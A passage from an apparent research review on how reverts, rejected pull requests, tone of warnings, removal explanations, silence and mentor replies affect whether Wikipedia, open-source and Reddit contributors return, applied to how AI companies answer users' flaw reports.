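| Another editor reverted the work | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| The article the newcomer had worked on was later deleted | 0.23 | 0.45 |
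| The revert was made with an automated tool (additional factor) | 0.51 | 0.12 |

The link between reverts and leaving weakened somewhat but remained after vandals and jokers were removed from the sample. This is the best evidence in the study that rejection itself drives people off, because the link should have disappeared if selection explained all of it. However, with 1,708 desirable newcomers, the factor of 0.61 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.85. Selection may also still explain part of the link, since well-meaning newcomers differ in commitment and skill. Someone who means well but doesn't know how Wikipedia works is probably more likely both to get reverted and to lose interest.

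The last row of the table concerns software that helped editors deal with a flood of new edits. Some programs, known as bots, revert obvious vandalism automatically. Others leave the decision to a person but speed it up. Huggle, for example, shows a queue of suspect edits and lets the user approve or revert each with one click. In 2006, none of the reverts of desirable newcomers' edits were made with such tools, but by 2010, 40% were.

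Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the tools made rejection both more likely and more impersonal. An editor working by hand can repair a clumsy sentence, but a tool with two buttons lets its user only accept or reject it. When newcomers asked about a revert on an article's discussion page, editors who had worked by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds shortcuts to the ordinary website, replied 53% of the time on average, and users of Huggle only 7%. Since Twinkle users replied almost as often as editors working by hand, the problem seems to have been less automation itself than a way of working that left no time for conversation.

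The large extra effect for desirable newcomers is uncertain, though, because its margin of error runs from almost no effect to a near-total loss. Huggle also selects edits that look like vandalism, so the well-meaning newcomers in its queue may have done worse work than those whom editors reverted by hand.

The wider pattern also appears outside Wikipedia. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) repeated most of the analysis on 769 wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that runs sites for fans and hobbyists. Editors reverted newcomers more as the wikis aged, fewer newcomers stayed, and the two trends were related. The wikis declined at a similar age but in different calendar years, so the arrival of smartphones or Facebook is unlikely to be the cause. The study could not test the part of the account about bots and tools because these wikis used too few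 of them. The link between reverts and newcomers leaving is now much less likely to be a fluke of one website, but selection could produce the same link on every wiki.

### Closed pull requests

Submitting a pull request usually takes more work than correcting a sentence, so programmers who do it might be harder to discourage. Legay, Decan and Mens (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, looked at about 91,000 pull requests to three large open-source projects and calculated how often people contributed again after each decision.

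| Share who contributed again | Ansible | Rails | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When maintainers had accepted the pull request | 85.6% | 83.9% | 95.5% |
| When maintainers had rejected it | 73.0% | 69.2% | 88.2% |

Most people came back even after a rejection. But in Ansible and Rails, the share who did not come back was nearly twice as high after a rejection as after an acceptance, and in Kubernetes it was more than twice as high. The odds of coming back after a rejection were between 35% and 46% of the odds after an acceptance, similar to the Wikipedia results.

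The raw comparison is very vulnerable to selection effects. Regular contributors send many pull requests and get most of them accepted, so they are overrepresented in the "accepted and returned" group. Legay and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that accounted for how many pull requests people had already sent and how long they had been contributing. In that analysis, a past acceptance rate ten percentage points higher was associated with only a 5% to 8% higher rate of sending the next pull request. This still doesn't separate discouraged contributors from those who were less able or less interested to start with, and the researchers call their work preliminary.

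Acceptance rates rose with experience. Among Ansible contributors, for instance, the rate went from 54.2% for first pull requests to 80.0% over the first 50. Contributors may have learned from practice, but the second figure covers only those who sent at least 50 pull requests, and they may have been better from the beginning. Maintainers may also have come to trust them.

The study treats all closed pull requests alike, although earlier research it cites found that most rejections happen because people work in parallel without knowing what others are doing. A change can be out of date by the time its author submits it. A reporter whose valid report turns out to be a duplicate is in a similar position, and it would be useful to know whether these reporters return more often than those whose reports were wrong. The study also mentions research by Zhou and Mockus on problem reports in open-source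 projects, which are more like reports of AI flaws than pull requests are. Zhou and Mockus found that newcomers who got a hasty and often negative response were less likely to become long-term contributors.

### Review before publication

Wikipedia also has a case where an entire community changed its rules on a known date. A system called FlaggedRevs hides edits by unregistered or inexperienced users from ordinary readers until a trusted volunteer approves them. Many Wikipedians feared that newcomers would hate this, because part of the pleasure of editing is seeing the result immediately.

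Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions that adopted the system. They compared almost two million newcomers whose first edits fell within 90 days before or after the change, and counted newcomers as returning if they started a second editing session within 60 days. Far fewer bad edits became visible, which was the system's main purpose. The researchers called its effect on whether newcomers returned "extremely small". They estimated that registered newcomers whose first edit did not get through had a 67% chance of returning before the change, and a chance about 2% lower afterwards. That difference had a p-value of 0.031, which misses the stricter threshold (p below 0.00625) they set because they were running several tests.

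In the same model, the odds of returning were about 3.6 times as high for registered newcomers whose first edit was published as for those whose edit was not, a much larger difference than the one associated with the rule change. But people whose first edit succeeded probably differed from those whose edit failed in all the ways described above. Newcomers did not choose whether to arrive just before or just after the change, so those two groups should have been about equally committed. Comparing newcomers by arrival date therefore deals with selection far better than comparing them by outcome.

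But the two comparisons also measure different things. FlaggedRevs delayed newcomers' work and kept it out of sight, but had no clear effect on the share of edits that reviewers rejected. It is therefore a good test of whether delay and invisibility put people off, but hardly a test of rejection. The system did not notify editors when someone approved or rejected their work, so some may never have noticed. Waiting times also varied widely. The median wait for edits by people without accounts was less than two hours on the German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on the Russian one, so an average across 17 communities could hide a real effect in the slowest.

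Tran and colleagues found no sign that the share of rejected edits fell after FlaggedRevs arrived, which counts against the idea that people become more careful when they know someone will check their work. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, people improved after a moderator rejected something they had posted, usually with an explanation.

### What an experiment would need

The clearest test of whether rejection drives contributors away would be to reject work at random and see who returns. Srinivasan and colleagues decided against this on ChangeMyView for practical and ethical reasons, and few communities would agree to discard good work for research. A gentler test is to help a random half of contributors avoid rejection. If rejection drives people away, more of that half should stay than of the other.

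The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has done a roughly similar test, though mainly to improve edits. In early 2024 it showed a random half of inexperienced editors on 11 Wikipedias a prompt when they tried to save new text without a source. Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reports that reverts of such edits fell by 8.6%. Of the 900 registered editors who saw the prompt, 71 (7.9%) made another lasting edit in their second month, as did 59 of the 867 (6.8%) in the comparison group.

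This is weak evidence about rejection. So few people returned that a gap this size would arise by chance nearly four times in ten. Both figures leave out everyone whose edit was reverted, the people whose return would matter most. The prompt also led some editors to give up before saving, so those who persisted may have been keener than the people they were compared with.

Among registered users, the prompt lowered the revert rate from 19.2% to 16.5%, sparing 2.7 people in 100 a rejection. For a rough estimate of the effect on retention, suppose that 7% of people return after an accepted edit and half as many after a rejected one. Sparing those 2.7 people would then raise overall retention by only about 0.1 percentage points, and an experiment would need more than a million people in each group to detect it reliably. The gap that Neisler observed is more than ten times as large, so even if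 it is real, it must have come mostly from something other than fewer rejections.

An experiment that prevented more rejections would need far fewer people. When the Wikimedia Foundation repeated the test on the English Wikipedia in late 2025, the revert rate on mobile devices was 33.3% with the prompt and 43.6% without it, according to its *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*. Under the most cautious statistical model, the difference could still be due to chance, and the published summary has no retention figures. But if a prompt did cut rejections by ten percentage points, about 80,000 people per group would be enough on the same assumptions. It is much easier to keep the decision the same and randomise its wording, as researchers have done with Wikipedia's warning messages.

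## What tone does, apart from the verdict

Suppose a parent reports that a chatbot, asked in Welsh about a child's medicine, gives the adult dose. Another user reported the same flaw a week earlier, so the company closes the new report. It could tell the parent in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | What the parent reads |
|---|---|
| Curt | "Closed." |
| Hostile | "Closed. Please stop wasting our time." |
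| Courteous but empty | "Thank you for writing. We value your feedback, but we are closing this report." |
| Courteous with reasons | "Thank you for writing. Another user told us about this last week and we are working on it, so we are closing your report as a duplicate." |

The replies all give the same verdict. The curt, hostile and empty ones differ mainly in tone, and none gives a reason. The two courteous replies are equally polite, but only one tells the parent that the flaw is real and that somebody is fixing it. A reply can also be hostile and give good reasons, as many Linux developers have found. Few studies vary verdict, tone and explanation separately. People tend to be rudest when they reject work, and friendly replies often explain more, so it is easy to mistake the effects of the verdict or the explanation for effects of tone.

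### Hostile comments on Wikipedia

Registered Wikipedia editors have talk pages where others can leave them messages. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) analysed all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian. Perspective API, a program trained on comments that human raters had labelled, scored each comment. A comment counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six measures, meaning that about eight in ten raters would have called it toxic. Many of these comments contained ethnic slurs. The study is therefore about abuse and would not have counted a merely curt reply.

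For each editor who had received a toxic comment, the researchers counted active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before and after it. They did the same for editors who had received only ordinary comments, and subtracted one change from the other:

(after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary)

People who edit a lot have more chances to be insulted, so the comparison group had to be similarly active. Smirnov and colleagues chose its members using the same formula that gives the chance that a flaw is reported at least once, with edits in place of conversations and toxic comments in place of reports.

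After receiving a toxic comment, editors lost an average of about 1.2 active days on the English and Russian Wikipedias, 1.9 on the French, and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the other three. These averages include both editors who carried on as before and editors who stopped altogether. A day counts as active even if the editor made only a trivial edit, so the researchers' total of 265 "human-years" lost on the English Wikipedia represents much less than 265 years of work.

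Newcomers seemed more vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. On the English Wikipedia, 53% of editors make a second edit, so a factor of 1.8 would reduce that to about 29%.

The comparison behind this figure is weaker, though. It compares edits followed by a toxic comment with all other edits, including those that nobody commented on. Smirnov and colleagues also linked each toxic comment to the editor's most recent edit, however old it was. An editor who returns the next day has often made another edit before anyone can comment on the first, while an editor who has already left can still receive a toxic comment a year later. Some of the departures may therefore have come before the toxic comment.

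Reverts could explain part of the difference too, since toxic comments are often reactions to an edit. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl found that reverts roughly halved the odds of staying. Even if every insulted newcomer had been reverted and nobody else had, that would lower the share who stayed only from 53% to 36%, a factor of about 1.5. Vandals may account for more of the gap, because they attract insults and seldom become regular editors.

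The words "associated with" in the title are therefore appropriate. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict elsewhere on Wikipedia could cause both the insult and the editor's withdrawal. Matching editors by activity doesn't remove this problem, because an editor in the comparison group may have received a thank-you instead. The loss was larger after more severely toxic comments, as it would be if tone had a real effect, but worse quarrels probably also lead to worse insults.

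Editors' own accounts strongly suggest that abuse has an effect. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% had stopped completely. The 5% figure is probably too low, since people who have left Wikipedia rarely answer its surveys.

### Changing the words of a warning

There is better evidence on milder differences in tone, thanks to an experiment in which everyone had already been reverted. Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012), in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, changed the warnings that editors send through tools such as Huggle and Twinkle. Bots and tools were by then sending at least 80% of the first messages that new editors received, so a small change to a template could reach a lot of people. For about two weeks in the autumn of 2011, the software chose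 one of three versions at random:

| Version | Voice | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Impersonal; the edit "appears to be unconstructive" | Use the practice page, summarise your edits, read the introduction |
| Personal with instructions | The sender gives a username, takes responsibility for the revert and invites questions | The same |
| Personal without instructions | As above, with a line about Wikipedia being written by "people like you and me" | None |

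Of the 4,512 people who received a warning, 2,451 opened it within a month, and the analysis covers only them. Leaving out the others does not bias the comparison, because nobody could see the wording before opening the message. However, better wording could not have influenced the 46% who did not open it. Most recipients had no account and could be identified only by an internet address, which might later pass to someone else, so the researchers measured most outcomes over 72 hours.

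The effects on retention were mixed. Among registered editors who had received messages before, the personal version with instructions cut the odds of continuing by 56% compared with the standard version. The personal version without instructions made no detectable difference to them, but it seems to have helped keep people who had never received a message on Wikipedia before. For registered editors in that group, the coefficients imply odds of continuing about 1.9 times as high as with the standard version.

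This result is encouraging for newcomers, but the evidence for it is weak. The regressions contain 72 coefficients for the effects of the new wordings, and chance alone would make three or four of them look significant. With about 800 readers per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences (around seven percentage points if half the readers would have continued anyway).

Wording had a clearer effect on conversation. Registered editors who got the personal version without instructions were more likely to write to the person who had reverted them, but people without accounts were not. The personal version with instructions reduced later article edits by about one per person among the least experienced, but not among people who had made four or more edits in the previous three days. None of the versions changed how often people received another warning, so friendlier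 wording did not seem to embolden vandals, which some Wikipedians had feared it would. The instructions achieved little, and only 16 people in the experiment used the practice page.

Geiger and colleagues describe the personal messages as much more successful on a variety of measures. That description fits the results for conversation but overstates those for retention. They also can't tell which part of the best message helped, because it was personal, had no list of chores, and added a friendly line about fellow contributors. Testing an impersonal message without instructions would have helped to separate these effects, but they did not do so.

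### Reminding reviewers that a newcomer is there

Another approach is to leave the wording to the reviewer but make the person whose work is under review more visible. In *NICE*, Halfaker, Song and colleagues (2011) built an add-on for the page where Wikipedians undo one another's edits. One version warned the reviewer if the edit's author had made fewer than 100 edits, another had a box for writing to the author without leaving the page, and a third had both. A control version only thanked the reviewer for taking part.

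The trial ran for five months and followed 487 people whose edits the volunteers had reverted. Newcomers reverted by someone using the warning were 20 percentage points less likely than those in the control group to cut their article editing substantially over the next month. With both features, the difference was 13 points and only marginally significant. The message box alone did not change newcomers' total activity, but newcomers in that group were 33 points more likely to do worse work afterwards, judged by how much of it others reverted. Experienced editors improved their work with all three versions, but with the combined version they were also less likely to increase their activity.

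The warning group had only 34 newcomers and the message-box group only 22. More importantly, the researchers assigned the versions to the reviewers, and only 26 reviewers used the add-on enough to count. One unusually kind or unpleasant reviewer could have shifted a whole group's results. Halfaker, Song and colleagues did not analyse what the reviewers wrote, so they can't show that the warning made anyone politer. The warning may instead have persuaded some reviewers to leave a newcomer's edit alone, in which case the trial changed verdicts as well as tone.

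### Rude reviews in open source

The Linux operating system has a reputation for harsh reviews. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to a public mailing list, and maintainers reply there. For *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021) read 1,545 emails sent between January 2018 and March 2019 about rejected patches. They called an email uncivil if any sentence conveyed an unnecessarily disrespectful tone, for example through name calling, mockery, threats or impatience.

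Ferreira and colleagues found that 112 of the 1,545 emails about rejected patches, or 7%, were uncivil. Another 56 expressed some mood but were civil, and the remaining 1,377 were purely technical. The researchers stress that two-thirds of the non-technical emails were uncivil, but the typical email was neither rude nor warm.

Maintainers wrote 86 of the uncivil emails. The developer dropped the discussion in 24 cases, accepted the criticism and made the changes in 19, went on discussing the patch politely in 18, and was rude in return in ten. In most of the remaining cases, the developer replied with a technical explanation. We can't tell whether rudeness caused the 24 silences, because Ferreira and colleagues did not count how often developers fell silent after a civil rejection. A developer who abandons one patch may also send another later, so silence doesn't necessarily mean leaving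 the project.

The rude emails often contained useful information. Maintainers were most often reacting to an unsuitable solution, a breach of the project's conventions or poor code, and many told the developer so. One complained irritably that the developer's email program had corrupted the patch, so the developer knew exactly what to fix. This may partly explain why so many developers complied. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that developers may also have complied because they have little power to object.

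Even experienced developers disagree about what is rude. At a session the researchers held at a Linux conference, half the participants considered one email civil, though two automated tools had classed it as negative. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained that it came from a colleague of 20 years who was not a native English speaker. A newcomer on the same thread had found the message unclear. A reviewer who is used to joking with colleagues may therefore misjudge how the same sentence sounds to a stranger.

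Open hostility is also rare. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) covers 124,757 conversations from 340 projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software, and reports that 0.76% were toxic. Toxicity was more common when maintainers had rejected the pull request, so a simple comparison of people who had and had not experienced it would partly measure the effect of rejection. The researchers left toxicity's effect on retention for future work. According to *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), newcomers are less likely than others to be targets on GitHub, contrary to earlier evidence. Abuse this rare can seriously harm the people who receive it, but it can hardly explain why most newcomers to a project don't stay.

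Ordinary first responses might matter more because there are so many of them. Researchers examined over 600,000 first responses to newcomers' first pull requests and found that most were positive. Newcomers who received interaction were more likely to contribute again, but the researchers' models were only modestly good at predicting who would, and features of the project, the contributor and the contribution had a large influence. A cold reply may discourage people, but weak contributions may also tend to get colder replies.

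### Explaining a removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. An explanation might change the others' minds or at least show them how to avoid another removal.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Shagun Jhaver and others, compares what Reddit users did after removals with and without explanations, using a sample of 32 million posts. It recommends "an educational, rather than a punitive, approach". *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) summarises the study as finding that explanations improved how people later posted in the same community. It also reports that notice of a removal and the moderators' reasons are important to whether users think it fair. UF Warrington College of Business describes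 a separate study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts, in which people broke fewer rules and wrote more popular posts after a removal. The association was stronger when they had received an explanation.

Comparisons like these can make explanations look more effective than they are. Moderators who explain may work in better-run communities, or may explain mainly to people who seem willing to learn. People also improve without help, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues credited removals on ChangeMyView with the fall in rule-breaking but not with other improvements.

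The largest reported benefit for retention comes from a platform where reviewers reject some newcomers' questions. Temple University (2025) reports that better explanations for a rejection raised retention by about 21.7 percentage points. Wattal, one of the researchers, said that "just being more friendly or being more informative can make a difference". However, the 21.7-point gain came from being more informative, so it supports adding reasons to a courteous reply but is little evidence of the value of courtesy itself.

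Explanations can also come before a person submits anything. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment in which Reddit showed some users the relevant rules while they were writing. Its automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of their posts. But human moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the posts these users submitted, perhaps because some people had learned to reword a forbidden post until the filter missed it.

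### Warmth, length and who signs the message

The largest recent study of wording complicates the case for friendly, detailed replies. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that each recipient had withdrawn, meaning that their posting fell unusually sharply, or resisted, meaning that moderators kept removing an unusually large share of their posts.

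Users resisted less after messages that had a warm tone or gave causes. They resisted more after long, elaborate messages, particularly if the removal was for poor quality or harmful content. Messages that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with slightly less withdrawal but more resistance. This might be an acceptable trade for a reporting channel, since reporters who argue are still reporting, though staff would have to read their arguments.

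The sender mattered too. Users withdrew least after messages from bots and most after messages from the whole moderating team's shared account, a gap of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderators using personal accounts came in between, close to the team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot seems to be applying a rule without judging anyone, while a team account leaves users unsure whether they could appeal to anybody.

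This seems to conflict with the Wikipedia experiment, where the best results came from a message with a person's name on it. The difference may be partly due to what the bots were rejecting. About 55% of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with 18% of the team accounts' messages and 15% of those from personal accounts. A new user can wait a week and try again, and nobody has criticised what the user wrote. Bots did keep their advantage within every type of violation, and it was larger for serious ones. But moderators chose when to write personally, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the sender or the wording caused the difference. The Wikipedia experiment was much smaller, but it assigned the wording at random.

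### Tone with the verdict held constant

An experiment in a real design contest tested the effect of tone more harshly than Wikipedia's warnings did. Researchers rejected entrants' ideas with an explanation, a non-committal reply or a rude one, and followed 315 people over several rounds. The kind of reply affected how people felt at first, but those feelings faded, and it hardly changed what people did afterwards. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share of people who came back, and contestants hoping to win may put up with more than volunteers would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hurt feelings make people leave.

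When the verdict is the same, wording affects how people feel about a rejection and whether they talk to the person who sent it. Its effect on whether they return is uncertain and may depend on experience, with first-time contributors perhaps gaining most from a short personal message. Researchers have linked hostility to larger losses of contributors, but in those studies the hostile replies also went to different people, after different work and often with a different verdict. The evidence for explanations is stronger than the evidence for courtesy, but much of it has the same weakness.

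An AI company could find out more easily than Wikipedia could whether the wording of a reply affects whether its reporters return. It could make each decision first, then choose at random between a courteous reply with reasons and one without, and count how many people in each group report again within six months. If 30% normally return, detecting a rise to 33% would take about 3,800 rejected reporters for each wording, and most of them would have to open the reply.

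## Silence, replies and help for newcomers

The parent who reported the wrong dose in Welsh might also get no answer at all. Staff may have fixed the flaw the same afternoon, queued the report, dismissed it or never opened it, and the parent can't tell which. People whose work is rejected can at least learn from the reason, if they get one, as users of ChangeMyView seem to have done, but a reporter who hears nothing has nothing to learn from and may conclude that reporting is pointless. An automatic acknowledgement hardly helps, since it shows that the form worked but not that anyone read the report.

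### Why a flag button rarely gets an answer

Most of the thinking about flag buttons concerns social media. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) call flags "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video service, users could click to report a post but couldn't give a reason, say how serious the problem was or take the report back. YouTube offered menus, submenus and a text box of up to 500 characters, but told users little about what happened next. Users had to presume that their report had joined a queue for a person, an algorithm or both. When sites removed a post, they often left no sign that it had existed, so the user who flagged it might not learn that the flag had succeeded.

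One explanation is the volume of material. In 2013 YouTube said that users were uploading more than 100 hours of video every minute, and perhaps no company could handle more detailed complaints on that scale. Crawford and Gillespie suggest that companies also benefit from flags with little detail and decisions they don't explain. A site that doesn't explain its decisions is free to ignore flags, and it can cite community complaints when it removes a post but explain them away when it prefers to keep one. Flags are also easy to abuse. From 2007 a group of bloggers organised their supporters to flag pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism, and a company may not want to tell such a group which of its flags worked.

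Facebook was an exception. Its dashboard showed users each complaint they had made, its date and how far the review had got. In Crawford and Gillespie's informal tests, Facebook answered within 24 hours and briefly explained its decision. They see this as a tactical response to criticism that the company was unresponsive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also contrasts YouTube, which only thanks users for a flag, with Facebook, which lets them track it. Very large companies can therefore tell people, at least in outline, what became of their flags, so the volume of flags alone doesn't explain the silence.

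AI companies may have less to tell users than platforms that handle flagged posts. When someone flags a post, the platform must keep it or take it down, and it could report that decision. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't have to lead to any decision about that answer. When ratings feed into training, as they did for the GPT-4o update, one person's click has almost no effect, and the company has no individual decision to report. It could still tell users later what it changed because of their ratings.

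*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) says that problems arise when platforms give users little indication of what happens after they flag something. Writers and journalists describe reporting online abuse as "shouting into the void", according to PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*. Neither finding shows how many people stopped reporting. The companies may not know either, since Crawford and Gillespie point out that a user who sees no point in flagging looks the same in the data as one who has no complaint.

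### Pull requests that go silent

Open-source projects keep public records of discussions that go silent. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,234 stalled pull requests from 19 popular projects, about 1% of all the pull requests in those projects. The projects used Stale bot, a program that by default labels a pull request after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later. To find out what had gone wrong, three experienced developers read 1,500 general discussions of stalled pull requests and 1,452 discussions attached to particular lines of code.

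In the general discussions, 76.6% of the reasons for stalling involved communication or availability. The author and reviewer had not interacted in 17.8% of cases. The author had stopped answering in 15.4%, the reviewer had stopped answering in 14.9%, and the reviewer had given no usable feedback after a first look in 11.9%. Explicit rejection accounted for 0.13%, or two cases in 1,500.

Discussions of particular lines showed more technical obstacles, such as failing tests and incompatible software, which made up 22% of the reasons. In another 14%, the author and reviewer appeared to agree on the substance, and only the final approval was missing. A contributor in that position has done everything asked but doesn't know whether the work will be used.

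Of the 7,042 people who had a pull request stall, 40% later submitted another to the same project. This figure can't be compared with the 69% to 88% that Legay and colleagues found after a rejection, because they counted pull requests, not people. Rahman and colleagues had no comparison group of contributors whose pull requests hadn't stalled. Some of the people who never returned probably let their pull request stall because they had already lost interest. Return rates ranged from 21% to 79% across projects, so a project's habits or the kind of contributor it attracts may matter a great deal.

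Rahman and colleagues recommend labels that make clear whose turn it is, such as "awaiting author" or "awaiting maintainer decision". A reporting channel could use similar labels, which would take much less work than personal replies. The Welsh-speaking parent could see from a label that the report was waiting for a specialist, without anyone having to write to them. The researchers did not test whether such labels bring people back.

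### When a mentor replies

Wikipedia offers a better comparison between people who got an answer and people who didn't. The English edition assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, and newcomers can send their mentor questions from their start page or while editing. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak examined the first questions of 34,073 newcomers between May 2021 and April 2026. About a quarter of the questions newcomers sent in that period never got a reply. The median wait for those that did was 5.7 hours.

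Mentors tend to answer people who would have been more likely to edit anyway, so simply comparing answered and unanswered newcomers would exaggerate the benefit of a reply. The researchers therefore recorded 164 characteristics of each newcomer and question from before any reply, including past edits, how many of them other editors had reverted, the length and politeness of the question, and the month. They used these to estimate each newcomer's probability of getting an answer and sorted the newcomers into ten groups by that probability. They compared answered and unanswered newcomers within each group, then averaged the ten differences, giving more weight to groups with more answered newcomers.

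The simple comparison showed a gap of 4.6 percentage points, and the adjustment cut it to 1.8 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.0). In the 14 days after a reply, 22.2% of the newcomers who received one edited an article, against an estimated 20.3% if they had received none. A reply also raised the share who edited on at least two different days by 1.8 points. The additional editors seem to have done acceptable work, since the share of newcomers who edited and had at least 80% of their edits kept rose by 1.9 points, while the share who edited and had fewer kept didn't change.

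It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Zhou, Chen and Budak followed 19,512 of the newcomers for a year and made eight comparisons for the period after the first two weeks. Only one difference was significant after they corrected for making several tests. In the second half of the year, 9.2% of answered newcomers edited an article at least once, against 7.7% of the others. The other seven differences were positive but small enough to be chance. Most newcomers in both groups had left by then, and fewer than one in ten edited an article in any month after the first.

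### How firm the 1.8 points are

The estimate depends heavily on when the 14 days begin for newcomers who never got a reply. Newcomers edit most in the first hours after asking. If the count starts at the question for unanswered newcomers but at the reply for answered ones, it includes the busiest hours of the unanswered, and a reply appears to reduce editing by 8.1 points. If it starts 19.2 hours after the question for every unanswered newcomer, a reply appears to add 3.7 points. Zhou, Chen and Budak instead started each unanswered newcomer's count after a delay drawn at random from the actual reply delays. This method would be biased if mentors were more likely to answer people who kept editing while they waited, but the researchers found no sign of that.

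They also tried starting the count for both groups at the same moment. The gain was 0.9 points counting from the question and 0.8 counting from 48 hours later, and both intervals included zero. These versions probably understate the effect, because the first includes hours before the reply arrived and the second counts people who got a late answer as unanswered. A gain of one to two points seems a fair estimate, provided the 164 characteristics cover the important differences between the groups.

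They may not. A newcomer with a free evening might write a clearer question and also edit more afterwards, and none of the characteristics measures free time. Statisticians express how strong such a hidden factor would have to be as an "E-value". If R is the share who edited with a reply divided by the share without, here 22.2/20.3 or about 1.094, then

E = R + √(R(R − 1)) ≈ 1.41

A factor that made people 1.41 times as likely both to get a reply and to edit could account for the whole gain. A ratio of 1.20 for each would be enough to bring zero into the interval. Factors of either strength are plausible. The 1.41 figure is low mainly because the gain is small, and a fairly weak factor can account for a small gain.

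Mentors were assigned at random, so newcomers with responsive mentors should be as keen as those with unresponsive ones. Comparing the two groups could therefore avoid the problem. Of newcomers whose mentor was in the most responsive third, 92.7% got a reply, compared with 55.5% of those whose mentor was in the least responsive third. But if a reply adds 1.8 points, this 37-point gap in replies would produce a gap of only about 0.7 points in editing, which is too small to detect reliably with roughly 10,600 newcomers in each group.

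### Which questions and which replies

The average doesn't show how results varied with what newcomers wanted. Zhou, Chen and Budak used a language model to sort the questions and checked its labels against those of two human readers.

| What the newcomer asked | Estimated gain from a reply (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules or norms are | 3.4 | 0.3 to 6.6 |
| How to do something specific | 2.4 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
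| Whether their own work was good | 4.0 | −1.2 to 9.1 |
| What to work on | −1.6 | −4.6 to 1.2 |
| Nothing about editing (greetings, off-topic messages) | 0.6 | −1.1 to 2.1 |

The estimate for questions about rules is well above the average, but it doesn't differ reliably from the estimate for all other questions. The gain differed reliably only for newcomers who didn't know what to work on, and it was 4.2 points smaller than everybody else's. A friendly answer may still leave these newcomers without a task, whereas somebody who asks how to add an image already has one and only needs information that a mentor can give in a sentence.

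A person who has just reported a flaw is perhaps most like the newcomers who asked whether their work was good. The estimate for that group is the largest in the table, but the group had only 1,864 people, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

Among newcomers who got a reply, its speed had the strongest link with later editing. A delay one standard deviation longer went with a 3.3 percentage point lower chance of editing an article in the following 14 days. Replies closer to the topic of the question went with more editing, by 1.5 points per standard deviation. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no reliable link for the other 17 features they measured, including the reply's length, politeness and number of questions.

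The result for speed is weaker than it looks. The 14 days begin when the reply arrives, and newcomers edit less as time passes, so those who waited longest would have edited less in that period even if the delay had done no harm. Mentors who reply quickly may also be better in other ways. It's still sensible to answer while the person is interested, but these figures don't show how much a company would gain from it.

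The researchers also read 54 replies to similar newcomers, some of whom kept editing and some of whom stopped. Of those who kept editing, 61% had received the answer in the reply itself, compared with 31% of those who stopped. The others had often received only a link to a help page. In one pair, the newcomer who stayed had received 25 words showing how to format a reference, while the one who left had received 88 words and three links. With so few cases and only one reader, this finding is just a reason to run an experiment. If it held for AI companies, the parent would be better off with "yes, that dose is wrong, and we are correcting it" than with a link to a page about how the company handles reports.

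### Four programmes for newcomers

A mentor can answer only the people who ask. Wikipedians have also tried several ways of contacting newcomers first, and researchers have compared those newcomers with others who were left alone.

| Programme | What newcomers got | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teahouse | An invitation to a page where experienced editors answer questions | Controlled experiment with invitations | More of those invited kept editing |
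| MoodBar | A box for saying how editing was going, with replies from volunteers | 64,652 newcomers with the box and 40,389 slightly later ones without it | Slightly more were still editing after 180 days |
| Wikipedia Adventure | A tutorial in the form of a game | Randomised experiment | No change in later participation |
| Newcomer Homepage | A start page with suggested tasks, help pages and a mentor | Randomised experiment with 244,060 accounts on 27 Wikipedias | Slightly more first edits, no change in retention |

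The Teahouse has the best evidence of lasting success. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a pilot project to support new Wikipedia editors, particularly those from groups underrepresented on the site. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) found that invited newcomers stayed at a higher rate in both the short and the long term, whether or not they had been very active before. The result depended somewhat on how staying was defined. According to *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, the short-term gain was significant when staying meant making at least one edit in weeks three to four, and the long-term gain was significant when it meant making at least five edits between the second and sixth months.

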